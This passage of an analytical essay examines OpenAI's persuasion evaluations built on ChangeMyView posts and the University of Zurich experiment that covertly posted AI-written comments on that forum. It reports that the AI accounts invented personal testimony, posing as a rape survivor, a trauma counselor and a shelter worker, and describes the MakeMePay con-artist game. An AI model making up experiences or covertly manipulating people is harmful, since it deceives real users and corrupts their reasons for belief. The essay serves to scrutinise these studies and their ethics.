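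## OpenAI's persuasion test built on ChangeMyView posts

OpenAI built a test on ChangeMyView posts to help it decide whether new models were safe to release. At the time, the company's policy for catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, covered persuasion, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. It could release only models that rated medium or below with their safety measures in place. The forum test was one of four that OpenAI considered when rating persuasion.

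### Scores from readers with no stake

OpenAI (2024) describes the method in the system card, or safety report, that it published for its o1 model in December. OpenAI (2025) used the same five steps for o3-mini the following month:

1. Collect existing posts from the forum.
2. Collect existing persuasive replies by people, to serve as a baseline.
3. Have models write replies that try to persuade the original poster.
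4. Show human evaluators a post with either a human reply or a model's, and have them score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
5. Gather 3,000 of these evaluations and compare the scores of human and model replies.

OpenAI's example is a post arguing that visitors should take their shoes off by default, because shoes carry dirt and hosts find it awkward to ask. On the forum, a reply succeeds if it changes the mind of the person who wrote the post. OpenAI's test had no deltas and instead used outside evaluators, who hadn't written the posts, to rate how persuasive they found the replies. The test's five steps don't include asking the evaluators what they believed before and after reading.

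The scores are outsiders' opinions about persuasiveness, although OpenAI writes that the test "aims to directly measure persuasiveness". In one study described earlier, crowdworkers' choices matched posters' awards little better than chance. In another, crowdworkers usually favored the reply they agreed with. An evaluator who already wears shoes indoors might give a high score to a reply defending the habit, even though it didn't change their view.

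The test has some advantages over counting deltas. An evaluator has presumably read the reply they score, while a poster may never reach the later comments in a thread. The test also gives early comments no advantage over later ones. The models' replies never appeared on the forum, whose moderators accept research on archived threads. But archived threads may be in a model's training data, so a model could rework an argument that had already won a delta.

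### Results from September 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI reports the results as a "persuasiveness percentile", which it defines as

percentile = probability that a random model reply scores higher than a random human reply

The first edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, includes a result for the much older GPT-3.5. The o1 models in the table are the safety-trained versions.

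| Model | Percentile |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% |

In December, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and the full o1 at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. In January, it placed GPT-4o, o1 and a nearly finished version of o3-mini in the same range. OpenAI defined "superhuman" as above the 95th percentile, which no model reached. It rated both o1 and o3-mini medium for persuasion.

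The result for o1-mini rose by at least ten points in three months, although OpenAI's description of the method didn't change. The December card mentions a switch to a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but neither change explains o1-mini's higher score. OpenAI may have used different human replies, different evaluators or an updated o1-mini. Without knowing which, we can't directly compare percentiles from different cards.

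Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in o1-mini's result. If OpenAI divided the 3,000 evaluations in September equally among the human replies and the six model versions it tested, each group had about 430, and the margin of error on a percentile was about three points either way. The rise is well outside that margin, but the 3.7-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview is only slightly larger than it.

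OpenAI compared the September results with those of a second test, in which people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages, one of them by GPT-4o. OpenAI called the models' rankings "strikingly similar" and took this as a sign that the tests were robust. The rankings did nearly match, but the distances between models were different. If GPT-4o beats human replies 78.1% of the time and o1-mini beats them 69.5% of the time, a standard model of contests predicts that o1-mini should beat GPT-4o about 39% of the time:

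odds against a human reply: GPT-4o = 0.781 ÷ 0.219 = 3.57; o1-mini = 0.695 ÷ 0.305 = 2.28

predicted win rate of o1-mini = 2.28 ÷ (2.28 + 3.57) ≈ 0.39

In the political test, o1-mini won 46.8% of the time, so it was much closer to GPT-4o than its percentile implied. Differences in subject and format could explain this. More importantly, outsiders judged which writing seemed persuasive in both tests, so even perfect agreement between the tests couldn't show that either one measures whether people change their minds.

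Small differences in the political test were also unstable. o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o in the December card and 53.3% in the January card, each time against the version of GPT-4o then in use.

### What a percentile leaves out

If a model is at the 82nd percentile, its reply scores higher than a single human reply in 82% of comparisons. This does not mean that the model persuaded 82% of readers or is more persuasive than 82% of people, and the percentile does not measure how much higher its replies score.

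If every human reply in the test scored 2 out of 5, a model would reach the 82nd percentile by scoring 3 on 82% of its replies and 2 on the rest. But if a 3 means that a reply has some merit without being convincing, few readers may have changed their minds. A model that scored 5 on half of its replies and 2 on the rest would reach only the 50th percentile.

| Invented model | Scores of its replies | Average gain over human replies | Percentile if ties count as losses | Percentile if ties count as half a win |
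|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, most of the time | 82% score 3, 18% score 2 | +0.82 | 82% | 91% |
| Much better, half the time | 50% score 5, 50% score 2 | +1.50 | 50% | 75% |

A developer worried about mass persuasion should probably worry more about the second model, even though the first has the higher percentile. Average scores would have helped, as would the rubric, to show what a score of 3 meant to the evaluators.

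The last two columns matter because ties must be common on a five-point scale, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted them. Its definition requires a model's reply to score higher than the human one, which would make a tie a loss. A model exactly as good as the human writers would then win less than half of its comparisons. If both groups' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a fifth of comparisons would be ties and the model would win only 40%. GPT-3.5's 50.2% could therefore mean that it equaled the human writers, if ties counted as half a win, or that it was somewhat better, if ties counted as losses.

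Ties also affect the threshold for superhuman persuasion. If more than 5% of human replies scored 5, the top score, and ties counted as losses, no model could reach the 95th percentile, because even a model that scored 5 every time would not beat those replies. The absence of superhuman results is therefore weak reassurance unless we know how many human replies scored 5.

In its summary, OpenAI describes o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive to human-written text on the same topics". This seems to conflict with its percentile results, in which a model reply outscored a human one 80–90% of the time, but both could be true if the model's replies usually scored only one point higher.

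### An unknown human baseline

OpenAI calls the human replies in its baseline "existing persuasive human responses", but doesn't explain how it chose them. They could be comments that won deltas, had high karma, or seemed persuasive to someone at OpenAI. OpenAI also doesn't report how many replies it used, how long they were, or whether the evaluators knew which ones came from a model.

Even if the baseline consisted of comments that had won deltas, a model at the 82nd percentile would not necessarily have beaten the forum's best arguments. Each of those comments persuaded one particular poster, and outsiders barely prefer them to losing comments. A model could therefore outscore them in the test and still win few deltas. If the baseline included ordinary comments, the comparison would be easier for the model, though perhaps not by much, because outsiders see so little difference between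 winning and losing comments.

Length could matter more, because people who volunteer their time on a forum may write less than a model. Researchers could check this by having the models write replies as long as the human ones.

Results from outside raters also depend on how researchers collect and count the ratings. In Dönmez and Falenska's study, most crowdworkers favored GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply over an awarded comment in 83 of 100 cases. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5 was 50.2%. The crowdworkers saw the replies side by side and the researchers counted the majority choice, which can make a slight preference look strong. OpenAI's evaluators scored replies one at a time. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model and different kinds of posts.

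OpenAI also concluded that its models do "not outperform top human writers". Testing this directly would require measuring top writers, for example by collecting replies from people who regularly win deltas and calculating each person's percentile in the same way. A person's replies vary in quality, so even an excellent writer might reach only the 80th percentile. In that case, several of OpenAI's models would have matched or beaten that writer, despite falling short of the 95th percentile.

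### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI used the test again in February 2025 for deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long reports. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), all the tested models again scored in the 80–90% range. By then, the test could hardly distinguish between recent models.

OpenAI also explained why a high score might not mean much danger. Deep research is slow and expensive to run, and someone running a mass persuasion campaign would probably choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. The company said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risks also depend on how people personalize and distribute content and how often others see it. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a test that shows each evaluator a single reply can't measure.

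In its card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI repeated this explanation and no longer listed the ChangeMyView test. It kept two games in which one model tries to manipulate another. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing what the word is. These games were easy to repeat, but they involved no people, and whether GPT-4o gives away imaginary money is poor evidence of how a person would respond.

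Counting successes ignores their size, which is a problem for deltas as well as for MakeMePay. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of MakeMePay conversations, more often than any other model, partly because it asked for only $2 or $3. Deep research received payments less often but took the largest share of the available money, 21%.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI released under the new version, lists three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It includes no persuasion test. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

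There is a reasonable case for the change. The forum test measured how outsiders rated single replies, and a company that detects a real influence operation learns more about the danger than it would from another score in the 80s. But investigations start after release, when a model may already have reached millions of people, and they can miss campaigns. Under the old framework, OpenAI also had to assign each model a persuasion rating, and a high enough rating would have blocked its release. The weaknesses of the ChangeMyView test were a good reason to replace it, but not to stop testing for persuasion before release.

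### Measuring beliefs and donations

Researchers had better methods available. The large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, measured how far opinions moved by comparing people's agreement after talking with an AI system with that of a control group. A model whose arguments were well written but changed nobody's mind would have zero effect by this measure, but its ChangeMyView percentile could still be high. Comparison with a control group also removes changes that would have happened anyway.

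In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also measured donations of real money, and their AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. Because giving costs money, a donation is harder to dismiss as politeness than a high rating or a delta. But it measures what someone does on one occasion, and people may give to a cause they already supported, so donations are a useful addition to a measure of belief but can't replace it.

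People on ChangeMyView choose a view they already hold. These studies mostly lack that advantage, although Costello and colleagues partly kept it by letting participants name the conspiracy theory.

Researchers could combine the two approaches without posting anything on the forum. For the post about shoes, they could recruit people who agree with it, have them rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and show each person a human reply, a model's reply, or an unrelated text. Everyone would rate their agreement again immediately after reading and a month later. If changes in agreement had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the average effects of human and model replies. The three groups would need about 2,100 people in total, fewer than the 3,000 evaluations OpenAI collected.

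## The University of Zurich experiment: design, award rates and what they show

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, without disclosing that AI had written them, and counted how many won deltas. OpenAI, by contrast, never showed its models' replies to the people who had posted the views.

The main source for the results is *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned extended abstract with two pages of text and four figures. It hasn't been peer reviewed. The team wrote it while the experiment was "still ongoing" and later decided not to publish the study. Retraction Watch keeps a copy because the original is no longer public. The abstract gives award rates with margins of error but not the number of awards, so readers have to work that out.

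### From a new post to an AI comment

The team's example is a post arguing that schools should pay teachers more in subjects that are hard to staff. The software first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, check whether someone could answer the post using only knowledge from before 2024. It skipped posts that failed, because at least one of the models that wrote the comments had learned nothing about later events. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability:

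- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalized:** the models also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Fine-tuned:** a version of GPT-4o, further trained on comments that had won deltas before the experiment, wrote the reply. The team calls this condition "Community Aligned".

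In every condition, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a model judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked comments for harmful content before they were posted. A semi-automated account posted the winning draft after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, centered on about 15 minutes.

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another. But the team assigned no posts to human writers, so its comparison between AI and people relies on whatever comments people happened to write.

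### Award rates and rankings

The award rates in the table are the shares of comments that earned an award. The AI rates cover comments on the 478 posts that the team analyzed, and the human rate covers root-level comments. The last two columns give the percentage of individual users whose award rates were lower.

| Condition | Award rate | 95% interval | Percentile, all users | Percentile, experts |
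|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human root-level comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The AI rates were therefore 3.3 to 6.7 times the human one. The team was right to leave out nested replies, because including them would probably have brought the human rate closer to the 1.1% in the older collection and made the AI's advantage look even larger. The team also counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies beneath it. This favors the human rate, because someone else may have written the reply that earned the delta.

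The percentiles are less reliable. They compare each condition's average with the records of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The "experts" among them had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began. The team writes that its best results approach "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks", but a ranking of forum users is weak support for that claim.

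An expert's rank can depend heavily on which comments the team counted. An expert who wrote 20 root-level comments and 80 follow-ups and won five deltas would have a rate of 25% per root-level comment, above all three AI conditions, but only 5% per comment, below all three. The team describes users' rates as shares of their comments but doesn't say whether it counted only root-level ones. The AI accounts apparently seldom followed up, since the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied has 1,532 comments from those accounts across 1,515 threads. If the users' rates include follow-ups, the percentiles overstate how well the AI did relative to users.

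Sampling error also means that the generic condition's true rank among experts could be well below the 96th percentile. The interval for its award rate reaches down to 12%, and about a fifth of experts had rates between 9.0% and 16.8%.

### More than half the posts dropped out

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded those that someone later deleted. That removed 583 posts, or 55%.

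The deletions came after the AI had commented, so the remaining posts may differ from the ones the team started with. Posters who lose interest may delete their posts, and they would probably have given few deltas. If so, the remaining posts came from unusually engaged posters, and the published rates overstate how often an AI comment earns a delta on a new post. Some deletions could have the opposite effect, since an embarrassed poster might give a delta and then delete the thread.

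A worst case is easy to work out. The following is arithmetic from the published rates, not a result that the team reported. If the three conditions had equal numbers of posts,

awards ≈ (478 ÷ 3) × (0.168 + 0.180 + 0.090) ≈ 70

award rate if no dropped post gave one = 70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

Assuming equal groups is reasonable, because groups of about 160 posts reproduce the published intervals. For example, 27 awards from 161 generic comments, 29 from 161 personalized ones and 14 from 156 fine-tuned ones would match all three rates and total 478 posts.

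Even in the worst case, the AI's award rate is 2.4 times the human rate. This comparison is harsh on the AI because it assumes that the AI won no awards on deleted posts but doesn't adjust the human rate. If the human rate also comes only from surviving posts, the same assumption would lower it too.

The result is less certain for the fine-tuned model. If each condition started with a third of the 1,061 posts, the worst-case rates are 8.2% for personalized comments, 7.6% for generic ones and 4.0% for fine-tuned ones. The interval for the fine-tuned rate, about 2.4% to 6.5%, includes the human rate, so whether the fine-tuned model beat the average human comment depends partly on what happened in the discarded threads.

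### A chosen draft against an average comment

The human rate of 2.7% averages over everyone who replied, from practiced debaters to people who wrote a single sentence, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. Longer replies also tend to win awards more often, and the AI comments were consistently long. Their median length in the released archive is 226 words, and half have between 200 and 256.

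The bell-curve model used earlier for model judges gives a rough idea of how much the contest between drafts could matter. Suppose a reply wins a delta when the combined effect of its text, the poster and luck passes a fixed threshold, and a judge picks its favorite of 16 human comments each time. If the judge can pick the winner of a matched pair 57% of the time, like an untrained model, the human award rate would rise from 2.7% to about 6%. If it is right 69% of the time, like the neural network trained in 2018, the rate would rise to about 14%. The Zurich judge's accuracy was probably closer to 57%. Its drafts may also have varied less than 16 comments by different people, which would have made choosing among them less useful.

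Speed could also have helped the AI, because a comment posted after 15 minutes will often be among the first. The team reports that its results held after controlling for the time between post and comment, but gives no figures. Tan and colleagues found that the earliest challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Even tripling the human rate would bring it only to 8%, so speed alone can't explain the gap.

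Speed and selection together might explain most of the sixfold advantage. Under the same assumptions, human comments that started from an 8% rate and then went through the weaker judge's contest would win awards about 15% of the time, which is within the interval for the generic condition. This calculation allows generously for speed, because it treats the average human comment as if it had arrived tenth. But it means a sixfold advantage doesn't require arguments six times as good, or even much better than those of a capable person who writes several drafts and promptly posts the best one.

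The filter for recent knowledge also helped the AI by removing posts about events it had no information about. People replied without such a filter, and the team doesn't report applying it to the posts used to calculate the human rate. But people could choose posts on subjects they knew well, which should have given them an advantage, since the AI had to answer whatever passed the filter.

The average human comment is a sensible comparison for estimating whether posters will meet more persuasive comments once AI accounts join the forum, because software can easily write 16 drafts and most people won't. That mismatch in effort makes it a poor comparison for testing whether AI argues better than people do. A fair test would require human writers to answer randomly assigned posts at a similar length and speed, with the same judge choosing among their drafts.

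### Hidden accounts

The team started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks, according to the researchers, as reported in Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still be used to read the forum, but other users can't see its posts. The study's abstract doesn't mention the bans.

Hidden comments can't win deltas, so if the team counted them as failures, its AI rates are too low. If it left them out, the bans shouldn't have changed the rates much, unless the 13 accounts that weren't banned were more persuasive for some other reason.

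Any underestimate is probably small. The first two weeks were about an eighth of the experiment, so at a steady pace of posting they would account for about 56 of the 478 analyzed comments. Even if all 56 were invisible, removing them would raise the overall AI rate only from 14.6% to 16.6%.

The bans could distort the comparison between conditions if they affected one more than the others. If all 56 hidden comments were in the fine-tuned condition, that condition's award rate among visible comments would be 14%, close to the other two. Random assignment of posts makes such an imbalance very unlikely, unless each account handled only one condition.

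### Totals that don't match

News reports give larger numbers than the abstract. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. Ho gives the moderators' figure of about 1,700 comments, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* says there were "more than 1,700". The released archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

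The archive may be missing 251 comments because they had already disappeared from Reddit. Administrata, a site that reposted 404 Media's story, reports that hundreds of the AI comments vanished overnight after the experiment became public.

The archive's 1,515 threads are harder to reconcile with the abstract's 1,061 posts. The accounts may have kept commenting after the team wrote the abstract. Jaidka and Ahmed found comments across five Reddit communities, and some of them may not have been part of the experiment. Comments by shadow-banned accounts could be in the archive but not in the team's count. The archive doesn't list the condition or model behind each comment, so outsiders can't use it to rebuild the 478 cases.

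The 137 deltas are nearly twice the roughly 70 implied by the abstract. The rest may have come from deleted posts, follow-up comments or threads outside the analysis. If 137 is the complete total, the AI earned a delta on between 6.6% and 12.9% of all 1,061 posts, which is below the 14.6% for the posts that survived. The lower figure counts only the 70 or so deltas implied by the abstract, and the upper figure assumes that all 137 came from different posts among the 1,061.

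The total of 137 deltas also fits the reported bans, which left 13 of the 34 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account. Divided among 13 accounts, 137 deltas average 10.5 each, which is within that range. If all 34 accounts had won at least six, the total would have been at least 204.

### Posts with no AI comment

In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (2025), Alpert and Adams of the University of Melbourne criticize the experiment for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts and the workings of the award system. They suggest that the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI. This is possible, but human commenters would have faced the same automated posters. It would explain the AI's advantage only if those posters were especially receptive to AI-written text, and nobody has shown that they were.

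A more serious problem is that the experiment had no control group of posts without an AI comment. Many people who post on ChangeMyView give someone a delta even when no AI has commented. An AI account that replies after 15 minutes may therefore receive a delta for an argument that a person would have made an hour later.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 posters give a delta to somebody when no AI takes part. When the AI comments on another 100 similar posts, 42 posters give a delta, and 17 of them give one to the AI. The AI's award rate is 17%, but only two more posters changed their minds than in the group without it.

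The team could have measured this by leaving a random half of the eligible posts alone and comparing how many posters in each half gave a delta to anyone. If about 40% of posters usually did so, 1,061 posts would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about eight percentage points. Deleted posts would be less of a problem if the researchers recorded deltas as they appeared and kept every post in the count.

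Hackenburg and colleagues used a design that deals with most of these problems. They randomly assigned each participant on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the same time, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject. They didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. The Zurich experiment has the advantage of a natural setting, since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants knew they had volunteered for a study. But Hackenburg and colleagues' result against elite debaters is much better evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people.

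### Personalization made no clear difference

Personalized comments won awards 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. With about 160 posts in each condition, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 7 points in favor of the generic comments to about 10 in favor of the personalized ones. The Decoder presents the personalized AI as the most persuasive, but the data can't establish which of the two was more persuasive.

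The results also don't rule out a useful gain from personalization. An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 17% to about 30%, but it would probably miss a smaller one. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.2 points would have required about 15,000 posts per condition. An earlier randomized trial cited by Jaidka and Ahmed found that a model's advantage over human debaters shrank when the model had no personal information about them.

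Personalization might have added little for several reasons. The guesses about posters may have been wrong, and the abstract doesn't report how accurate they were. Age and location may also have little to do with most of the views people post. Above all, the generic comments were already partly tailored to the poster because the models had read the post, and a poster's explanation of their view is probably more useful to a challenger than their age.

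Giving the models another poster's profile, like the swapped histories suggested earlier for prediction, would help separate these explanations. If the models did worse with mismatched profiles than with none, they were using the details, and wrong guesses could have hidden a benefit.

### The model trained on awards did worst

The fine-tuned model won deltas about half as often as the other two versions. The whole-number counts above give p-values of about 0.04 for the difference from the generic condition, 0.02 for the personalized condition, and 0.015 for the two combined. The estimated gap from the combined conditions is 8 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 15. The result is probably not due to chance, but it depends on only about 14 awards.

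The model probably learned something about persuasion from the successful examples, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the fine-tuned condition also used a different set of models. Its 16 drafts all came from GPT-4o, while those in the other two conditions came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. One of the other models may have written better arguments, or a more varied set of drafts may have given the judge more to choose from. GPT-4o might also have had an award rate of only 9% without the extra training.

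Alternatively, training may have made the comments more like those people write on the forum, and that style may persuade less. People often write quickly and answer only part of a post, whereas a chatbot's usual reply is orderly and complete. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5's replies to awarded human comments, which provides some support for this explanation, although the crowdworkers hadn't written the posts.

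The model may also have learned to write typical winning comments, when a high award rate required excellent ones. Past winners succeeded partly because of luck and the particular person they answered, and neither advantage carries over to a new comment written like them. By the rough estimate given earlier, the text accounts for between a fifth and a third of what decides a matched pair. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a comment as good as the typical past winner would win only about 7% to 11% of the time with a new poster. The fine-tuned model's 9.0% is in that range, but choosing the best of 16 drafts should have raised the rate further, so the match doesn't confirm this explanation.

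This last explanation also fits the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues got from training models on successful conversations.

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers add one more condition:

| Possible explanation | Condition to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone produces weaker drafts than the mix of models | GPT-4o without extra training | It also wins about 9% |
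| The forum's style is less persuasive | Generic comments rewritten in that style, with the same arguments | Their rate falls toward 9% |
| The model copies typical winners | GPT-4o trained on matched pairs to prefer the winning reply | It wins clearly more than 9% |

Another useful test would be to train GPT-4o on comments that failed to win a delta. If that model won deltas as often as the one trained on winning comments, the original training had taught the forum's style but nothing about what earns an award.

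Detecting a difference between a 9% rate and a 17% rate with 80% power takes about 275 posts per condition, but only about 160 remained in the Zurich experiment. Researchers could run these comparisons with recruited volunteers and ask whether they would give a delta.

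## What the Zurich accounts wrote, and the dispute over the experiment

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed all 1,532 of them and found that the accounts often argued from personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. These invented experiences affect how well the deltas measure argument quality, and they became one of the main complaints against the experiment.

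### Disagreement, sources and personal experience

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment for references to identity, ways of agreeing, disagreeing or claiming authority, and reasoning that resembles well-known cognitive biases. The table gives the main counts for identity, agreement and authority.

| What the comment did | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected someone | 1,429 | 93.3% |
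| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Conceded or agreed with something | 1,112 | 72.6% |
| Claimed authority from personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Referred to someone else's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 657 | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |

The number of comments that conceded something and the number that disagreed add up to 1,009 more than the total, so at least 1,009 comments, about two-thirds, did both. The accounts claimed personal experience about 17 times as often as formal expertise. Other users can't check what a stranger says about their own life the way they can look up a law or a study.

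The 46.1% is not reliable evidence of personalization, because some of these comments may only have mentioned a group that the thread was about. Jaidka and Ahmed define this label as a reference to the other person's characteristics, but the model also applied it to the word "teenagers" in a comment about why people seek mental health diagnoses.

The most common bias label, applied to 43.8% of comments, was the availability heuristic, which here means using a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. Representativeness, or judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype or story, was second at 40.5%, and attribute substitution, or answering an easier question in place of a hard one, was third at 40.4%. Overconfident claims were fourth at 27.2%. Confirmation bias, which the coding limited to dismissing counterevidence, was fifth at 24.4%, although the paper's discussion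 calls it especially prevalent.

In one comment that received three bias labels, an AI account accused a poster of favoring rule by intellectuals. It claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues "better than most political analysts". The AI invented this anecdote, and even a true one would be weak evidence about voters in general.

The labels describe the comments, not their effect. A poster could ignore the construction workers and still be persuaded by another part of the comment.

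### How reliable the counts are

Two people checked the bias labels on 400 cases, 50 for each of eight biases, and agreed with the model 94.7% and 96.0% of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed treat these figures as an upper bound because they had used the same cases to improve the model's instructions. The checkers also judged labels the model had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had labeled the comments themselves.

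The authors checked the other labels less thoroughly. They reviewed 50 comments with identity labels and 50 without, and found no systematic errors. For authority and agreement, they relied on an earlier study that had validated the same scheme on ChangeMyView.

Jaidka and Ahmed also compare the accounts' comments with human ones, using figures from earlier papers. In those papers, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources, and agreement was about as common as disagreement. The AI comments differed on all three points. But the human comments came from other threads, and the forum's rules could explain some of the difference. They require a direct reply to challenge the post, so almost all direct replies should contain disagreement, whoever wrote them. Jaidka and Ahmed leave a comparison with human comments in the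 same threads to future work.

The archive doesn't record which condition produced each comment, so it can't show whether the model trained on past winners invented more experiences than the others did. The study also didn't link any of these tactics to deltas.

### Invented survivors, counselors and relatives

The forum's moderators listed some of the false identities in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

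In February 2025, one account commented on a post about sexual violence against men, claiming to be a male survivor of statutory rape. According to the comment, which 404 Media reprints, he was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him and several other boys, and everyone kept quiet. The comment also described how he felt about it two decades later. Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen "firsthand" how setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable people.

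In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes a comment that included an invented family. The account claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose parents came from El Salvador, and said that nearly all her relatives favored tight immigration control. It also described her father's amnesty in 1993 and her mother's birth just inside the US border.

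The team had planned for inventions like these. Willison quotes a prompt from a document of planned instructions that barred the model from lying about "facts and real events" but allowed it to make up a persona and share details of past experiences. This distinction fails when the experience is the evidence. Someone who says they work at a shelter and have seen a political message harm the people there is making a factual claim about both themselves and the shelter.

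The team's check for harmful comments was unlikely to stop these inventions. A reviewer who followed the prompt's rules would have had no reason to reject a comment by an invented survivor if it seemed harmless.

### A delta for false testimony

A poster who gives a delta to a comment containing an invented story may have sincerely changed their mind. The delta then accurately records persuasion, but the evidence that persuaded the poster was made up.

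How much the invention matters depends on what support is left for the argument after the invented details are deleted. The story about the family from El Salvador could illustrate that some immigrants favor strict border control, which a survey might confirm. A poster persuaded of this by the story would have a false reason for a belief that may be true. The shelter worker's claim is harder to support without the invented details, because the worker is the only witness to the harm.

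Fabricated experiences could also explain part of the AI's high award rate. Willison suggests that the experiment may have compared debaters who could make up experiences with debaters who told the truth, regardless of whether people or machines wrote the comments. People can also lie on an anonymous forum, but the model could invent a person with whatever experience suited the post, which an honest commenter could not do.

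The claimed identities may have had a modest effect. In the older threads that Nabhani and colleagues studied, comments that told stories had 1.86 times the odds of a delta. If a claimed identity helped the Zurich accounts equally, removing it from the 43% of comments that had one would lower an overall award rate of 14.6% to about 11%, still about four times the human rate. The real effect could be larger, because a model can generate whichever story is most useful, or smaller, because posters may distrust convenient stories.

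No published study appears to have tested whether the comments with invented identities won more deltas. Researchers could use the archive for a rough test by finding the same threads in an independent copy of the forum, identifying the winning comments from DeltaBot's confirmations, and comparing the 657 comments that claimed an identity with the 875 that didn't. They would have to exclude comments Reddit had hidden from users. If all 137 reported deltas went to comments in the archive, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about four percentage points, such as 11% against 7%.

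Even if comments with claimed identities clearly won more awards, that wouldn't prove the identities caused the awards. The researchers prompted the model to adapt its strategy to the tone of the post, so it may have used personal stories mostly in replies to people already receptive to them. A better test would be to tell volunteers that some of the material might be invented, then show them two versions of one comment, with and without the claimed identity.

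### The researchers' defense

The University of Zurich's Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce polarization in political debate. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. The researchers told neither the moderators nor the users until they had finished collecting data.

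The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. They argued mainly that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule against AI comments. In forum replies that Ho quotes, they said earlier experiments had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants, and couldn't show how people behave when they don't suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them. A malicious user of AI wouldn't ask for consent, so in their view "an unaware setting was necessary".

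The researchers also argued that the risk was low because ChangeMyView users ask for arguments against their views, a person had reviewed each comment, and the disclosure in March was part of the approved plan. They estimated that the 13 accounts Reddit hadn't shadow-banned posted only 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that averaged 7,000. According to Engadget, they added that malicious users could already use the same technology to manipulate elections or incite hatred.

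The comparison with 7,000 comments understates the experiment's reach. Each AI comment was an attempt to change one person's mind, so the share of posters who received an AI comment would be a better measure than the share of all comments that were AI-written.

Human review may also have been less protective than it sounds. The researchers said none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that one comment argued there was some merit in the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center.

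### The moderators and Reddit

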